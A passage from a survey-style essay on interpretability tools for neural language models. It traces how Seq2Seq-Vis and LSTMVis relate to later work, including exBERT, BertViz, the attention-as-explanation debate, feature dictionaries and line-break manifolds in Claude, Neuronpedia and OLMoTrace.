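However, Seq2Seq-Vis does not let users change the hidden states directly, such as by overwriting an encoder vector or switching off a unit, as Lakretz and colleagues did in their study of grammatical number. Users can change the words that go into the encoder and decoder, but have to judge the vectors mainly by their neighbours.

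The corrections also apply only to the sentence on the screen, since the tool leaves the model's weights unchanged. Fixing an error permanently requires separate work on the model or its search. Gehrmann, Strobelt and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Interaction with Deep Learning Models through Collaborative Semantic Inference*, classed Seq2Seq-Vis as a tool for "interactive observation". Its user can change an input or constrain an output and see what happens, in order to understand the model's decision.

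### Dates, summaries and a loop

As with the parentheses in LSTMVis, the team included a task whose correct answers they knew exactly. A model read dates one character at a time and rewrote them in a standard format. When it wrote the month, its attention fell on "r" and "c" for "March 21, 2000" and on "y" for "May 21, 2000", since both months begin with "Ma". The encoder's paths across the map for the two dates separated around the same letters. At the "a" in "May", the neighbours were almost evenly split between examples of March and May.

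A second case used a model that shortens news sentences, applied to one about a Russian minister's call for a joint front against terrorism. By choosing different words from the prediction lists, the user could get summaries of five to thirteen words. Replacing "for" with "on" made the model insert "on world leaders", which kept the sentence grammatical, while starting with "moscow" or "russia" instead of "russian" made the summary shorter. The alternatives also had fairly high probabilities, so a single close choice between words could determine the length of the whole summary. The team later gave the underlying system ways to constrain length and word choice.

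In a German sentence translated by the largest model, the verb "gesprochen" (spoken) comes at the end, but in English it must come soon after the subject. When the model produced "he", some of its attention was already on "gesprochen". The decoder vectors for "he" and "spoke" were close together, and in the neighbouring training examples the next word was often a form of "speak". Strobelt and colleagues interpret this as the decoder anticipating the verb. That is plausible, although any decoder vector has to contain information about the next word. Lee and colleagues caution that such attention patterns can mix the alignments of several possible sentences, because the model sets its attention weights before it chooses a word.

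In the last example, an under-trained English–German model repeats itself, producing "in Stuttgart in Stuttgart". The small pictures show its decoder vectors returning to nearly the same region after each repetition, which helps explain the loop, since similar vectors tend to lead to similar predictions. The user can break the loop by forcing a different word, but Strobelt and colleagues did not solve the general problem.

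### Reception and later translation tools

Strobelt and colleagues chose all these cases themselves. They did not run a controlled test of whether people find faults faster or more accurately with the tool. In such a test, researchers could plant a known fault in one stage of a model and count how many users locate it. Two months after the release, the team reported more than 5,500 page views and 156 stars on GitHub. The most common request was for versions that worked with other machine learning software. Strobelt told VentureBeat that the team was discussing how to use the tool within IBM.

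*Visual-Interactive Neural Machine Translation* (Munz, Väth and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool for translating whole documents, with an attention display and beam search tree similar to those in Seq2Seq-Vis. Users can correct a translation by fixing its first words. Unlike Seq2Seq-Vis, the tool also retrains the model on the user's corrections. In one document, the model mistranslated the German abbreviation "MÜ" (machine translation) all 29 times. After the researchers corrected fewer than five instances and retrained the model, it translated all or almost all of the others correctly.

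Two of their examples are useful to compare with "dunkel". In one, a transformer dropped the word "zweisprachigen" (bilingual), and its attention to that word was very low. The model in the "dunkel" case lost a word despite strong attention to it, so the display can help distinguish the two situations. In the other example, the system translated the heading "Beispiele" as "Examples" more than once. The correct translation appeared only when the researchers increased the beam size to four, the kind of remedy Strobelt and colleagues had proposed.

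Munz and colleagues also asked eleven experts to try an early version and rate it from 1 to 7. The attention display and the beam search tree both averaged 5.6 for effectiveness. Opinions differed more about interacting with the tree, which averaged 4.5. One of the five language-processing experts gave it a 1 and another gave it a 2, while two other participants gave it a 7. Several had trouble with long sentences because the tree did not fit on the screen. The ratings are encouraging evidence for the displays, but they are opinions about a different system, and the researchers left a comparison with manual translation to future work.

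An extended version of the paper, *Visualization-based improvement of neural machine translation* (Munz, Väth and colleagues, 2022), added computer-based experiments on specialised documents. The experiments showed that the system could improve translations and reduce the editing needed afterwards. They tested its measures for finding bad sentences and its retraining of the model, neither of which Seq2Seq-Vis has.

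## What carried over to tools for transformers, 2019–2026

By 2018, when Seq2Seq-Vis came out, language research was already moving from recurrent networks to the transformer. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for every token at every layer. Within a layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and a small network then processes each token's vector separately. If the rows of $Y$ are the token vectors, one head computes

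$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(YW_q)(YW_k)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) YW_v$$

An attention head in a transformer uses learned matrices to turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot products of queries and keys set the attention weights, and the head outputs a weighted average of the values. Seq2Seq-Vis displayed one set of attention weights between two sentences. The smaller version of BERT, a 2018 transformer trained to fill in hidden words, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 sets for a single text.

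LSTMVis's line chart does not suit a transformer. An LSTM has to carry anything it will need later from step to step, so a value that stays high throughout a phrase may be storing such information. In a transformer, a token can get information directly from a distant one through attention, so no value has to stay high in between. A transformer also has no single state to plot. The smaller BERT, for example, has 768 values per token at each of its 12 layers.

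Some parts of LSTMVis and Seq2Seq-Vis carried over to tools for transformers, and in a few cases the later papers acknowledge this. In other cases, a newer tool does something similar without crediting them, and its developers may well have arrived at the idea independently.

### exBERT

exBERT is the clearest descendant of LSTMVis and Seq2Seq-Vis. Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019) describe it as "inspired by" the two earlier tools, both of which Strobelt and Gehrmann had worked on. exBERT kept their search feature, in which the user picks a token and the tool finds tokens with similar vectors in a collection of annotated text.

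The tool ranks matches by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Unlike with the plain dot product in Seq2Seq-Vis, longer vectors do not score higher because of their length. The tool lists the top 50 matches, as LSTMVis did, and adds histograms of their parts of speech and grammatical roles.

Users of exBERT can also search by attention heads. The tool scales the outputs of a layer's heads, joins them into one vector, and sets the parts from unselected heads to zero. The search then returns tokens for which the selected heads produced similar outputs.

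In the main example, the researchers hid the word "escape" in "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city" and searched *The Wizard of Oz* for vectors similar to the blank's at each layer. At layer 1, the blank's vector mostly matched punctuation and words like "the", so it held no useful information about the missing word. Some verbs appeared among the matches at layer 5, and verbs were clearly dominant from layer 6 onward. At the last layer, the model's guesses included "see", "hear" and "breathe".

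A search by heads gave an earlier sign, at layer 5. The closest matches for all the heads together were already mostly verbs, and in 18 of the 50 the heads attended most to the verb's direct object, as "din" is in the example. No single head accounted for this. The six heads that attended most to "din" together picked out objects of prepositions instead, while heads 6 and 9 together picked out direct objects but also words like "the".

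This supports LSTMVis's decision to work with sets of units, but the finding about heads 6 and 9 is tentative. Twelve heads can form 66 pairs and 4,095 combinations of any size, so a user who keeps trying may find one that fits by chance. Hoover and colleagues report the result for one sentence and one book, and they don't say how often 50 random verbs would show the same pattern.

### Attention alone

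BertViz, described in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019), shows only attention. It has three views: attention lines for chosen heads, thumbnails of every head in the model, and the individual query and key values that produce the weights. Vig based the first view on a 2017 tool by Llion Jones. The paper cites Seq2Seq-Vis as an earlier attention display and as a precedent for letting users edit attention, which Vig left to future work.

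BertViz's display can suggest specific hypotheses. For example, after the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question", one attention head in the language model GPT-2 connected "She" to "nurse" and "He" mainly to "doctor", so that head may be a source of gender bias. But BertViz did not show the value vectors, so a user could see which tokens a head drew on but not what information it took from them.

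In one exBERT example, a search showed that a head's output contained grammatical information that was not visible in its attention pattern. The head, in layer 2, always attended to the next word, so an attention display would suggest that it tracked only position. When Hoover and colleagues searched for words where the head's output was similar to its output at "of", the matches were mostly other prepositions, often followed by a possessive such as "his" or "her".

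### Is attention an explanation?

A dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions gave Hoover and colleagues another reason to show representations. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of how much each word mattered. They could also replace a model's attention weights with very different ones and get equivalent predictions, which makes it hard to see how either set of weights could explain the prediction.

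Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first finding but not the argument based on replacing attention weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, ignoring the part of the model that computes them. The average film review has 179 tokens, and the new weights only have to preserve a single positive-or-negative score. Many sets of weights can do that, so finding one doesn't show that any trained model would use it. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one.

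In "Attention is not not Explanation" (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed several tests of whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. The simplest gives every word equal weight. This barely reduced the scores on two sets of news articles, so those datasets could not answer the question. As the paper put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". In another test, they trained models to make nearly the same predictions as the original with different attention. They then gave various attention weights to a simpler network that looks at each word without its context. If the weights reflect which words matter, they should help this network too.

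| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 |

The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Whether the original weights are arbitrary appears to depend on the task. For diabetes records and film reviews, they were much more useful than the alternatives, so they were not arbitrary. For anaemia, the alternatives worked equally well, as Jain and Wallace would have expected.

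Both sides drew their main conclusions from LSTM classifiers, which have one layer of attention. In a transformer, later layers attend to vectors that already mix information from many tokens, so a thick line to a word may not mean that the word itself mattered. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that a filtered version of the weights has a causal role in transformers' outputs. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) still describes the matter as a debate.

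exBERT's response was to show attention and representations side by side. This helps a user notice when the two disagree, as with the head that attends to the next word. But a vector's neighbours are no better than attention weights as evidence that the model uses what they have in common.

### When top matches mislead

A unit's top matches can also show different patterns in different datasets, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They took one vector per sentence from BERT's last layer and looked at the ten sentences with the highest value for a given unit. For unit 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meanings of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels were about people taking things out of bags and pockets.

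Anyone who had looked at only one of these collections would have had a convincing but wrong account of the unit. Across four collections, the annotated units showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the lists for single units, 82 per cent of the lists for random directions in the vector space, and 14 per cent of the lists of randomly chosen sentences.

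The result for random directions is the most damaging, because it makes a list of similar sentences hardly any evidence that a unit is special. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the result to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the sentences furthest out in almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences change with the collection. Annotators contributed too, since some found patterns far more readily than others.

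exBERT's search is slightly different, because it looks for neighbours of a whole vector instead of extreme values along one direction. It still depends on the text searched, however, and a children's novel contains few examples of many kinds of sentence. Hoover and colleagues designed the tool to work with any collection, so a user can at least repeat a search elsewhere. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend doing exactly that.

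Later researchers added other checks. In a May 2026 note on Anthropic's interpretability site, Goel, Kauvar and Turner write that top examples are still the standard way to characterise a learned feature, but that they also look at which output tokens the feature directly makes more likely. Other researchers write artificial texts that vary one property at a time, or change the feature and observe the output. One study of line breaks used both methods.

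### From one unit to a curve

That study also shows how far the object of inspection has changed since 2015. Researchers now often work with learned features instead of units. A model can store more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction that involves many units at once. To recover these directions, researchers train a second network to approximate each vector $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

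Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is its strength. There may be millions of features, but training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero for any one token, so only a few need interpreting at a time.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used a dictionary of 10 million such features to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, breaks lines in text of a fixed width. In one prompt with a limit of 50 characters, the current line has reached 42 and the next word is "aluminum", which will not fit. Predicting the line break requires the length of the current line, the maximum line length and the length of the next word, but the model receives tokens, which do not state how many characters they contain.

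Ten features tracked the position in the line. Each was active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65. The ranges overlapped and became wider further along the line. The researchers then averaged the model's vectors at each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variance among them. The ten features lie at intervals along this curve, and the two or three active at any moment give the approximate position.

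A curve keeps neighbouring counts, such as 41 and 42, distinct without very long vectors. On a straight line, the vectors for counts near 150 would have to be very long to achieve the same separation. The curve also lets attention heads compare the count with the line width. One head in effect rotates the curve until each count lines up with a slightly larger width, so its attention to the previous line break rises as the end of the line approaches. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they estimate the remaining space more precisely.

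To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues first removed the dimensions that contain it. Predictions became much worse where a line break came next and changed little elsewhere. They then replaced the average vector for the true count with the average for another count $c$:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

Making this change within the six dimensions, at three early layers and the last two tokens, was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. The researchers also noticed that some of the counting heads respond to "@@", a marker in records of code changes. Inserting it into the aluminium prompt without changing the line's length disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. This is particularly good evidence because they predicted the effect from their account of the mechanism and then tested it on new text.

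Early in the project, the researchers had dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but they could not tell how the features differed by reading the top examples for each one. The differences became clear only when they ran the features on artificial text wrapped at known widths.

The contrast with the line-length unit of 2015 is striking, but the two cases are not directly comparable. Karpathy's network processed one character at a time, so every step added exactly one to the count, whereas Claude has to add up tokens of different lengths and adapt to any line width. Karpathy and colleagues also examined only single units, so their network may have had a similar curve that nobody looked for. There is also no documented line of descent from the earlier work to the later. The 79 references in the 2026 archival version by Gurnee and colleagues include neither the 2015 work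 nor LSTMVis or Seq2Seq-Vis, though they include a 2019 paper on counting in LSTMs that Gehrmann co-wrote.

Two later studies suggest that the curve is not unique to Claude. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (ICML 2026), Chaudhari trained a small transformer to break lines. A counting curve appeared at about the time the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Removing the relevant dimensions had no effect early in training but did more harm as the curve formed.

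Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found a similar curve in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They trained the model to bring its vectors closer to an ideal helix, without giving it the correct line breaks. Its average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the correct answers. However, copying only the improved curve into the original model lowered the error just slightly, to 12.9. Training towards the helix must therefore also have changed other parts of the mechanism.

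### Current interfaces

Neuronpedia, a public site created by the engineer Johnny Lin, resembles LSTMVis most closely. A user can enter text and search more than 50 million features and other directions for those that respond most strongly, much as LSTMVis first finds the units active in a chosen phrase. Each feature has a page of top examples, which serve the same purpose as LSTMVis's match list. The page also shows how often the feature is active, which tokens it promotes, and how it responds to text the user types in. These additions help with the problem Bolukbasi and colleagues identified, since a user can quickly try sentences the examples do not cover.

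Neuronpedia also hosts attribution graphs, which, like Seq2Seq-Vis, are meant to trace one output back through the model. Each node in a graph is a token, a feature or a possible output, and each link shows how much one node contributed to another. Anthropic released open-source software for making these graphs in May 2025, and *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) announced a version that generates them on demand. Users can change a feature's strength and see how the output changes, whereas Seq2Seq-Vis allowed such experiments only with words and attention weights.

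The original graphs treat attention weights as fixed, so they show what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did. This is a serious gap for the line-break task, because the comparison of count and width happens in the attention weights. A 2026 update from Neuronpedia added graphs that also trace attention.

Like Seq2Seq-Vis, OLMoTrace links a model's output to training text. It works with OLMo, a family of language models whose training data is public. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) cites neither of the earlier tools, and its method is quite different. The system finds the longest stretches of a response that occur word for word in the training data, keeps those made up of the rarest combinations of words, and shows up to ten documents for each. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds, whereas Seq2Seq-Vis searched a small sample of the training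 sentences.

OLMoTrace achieves that coverage by comparing words instead of internal vectors. It can show that a phrase occurred in training, but not what state the model was in when it produced the phrase. It also misses sources with the same meaning but different wording. In tests on computer code with renamed variables, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found OLMoTrace ineffective for passages longer than 15 tokens, because each new name breaks up the match. A search by vectors might still find such a source, although nobody has run one over trillions of tokens. As with the neighbours in Seq2Seq-Vis, a match does not show that the source caused the output, and Liu and colleagues warn users of this.
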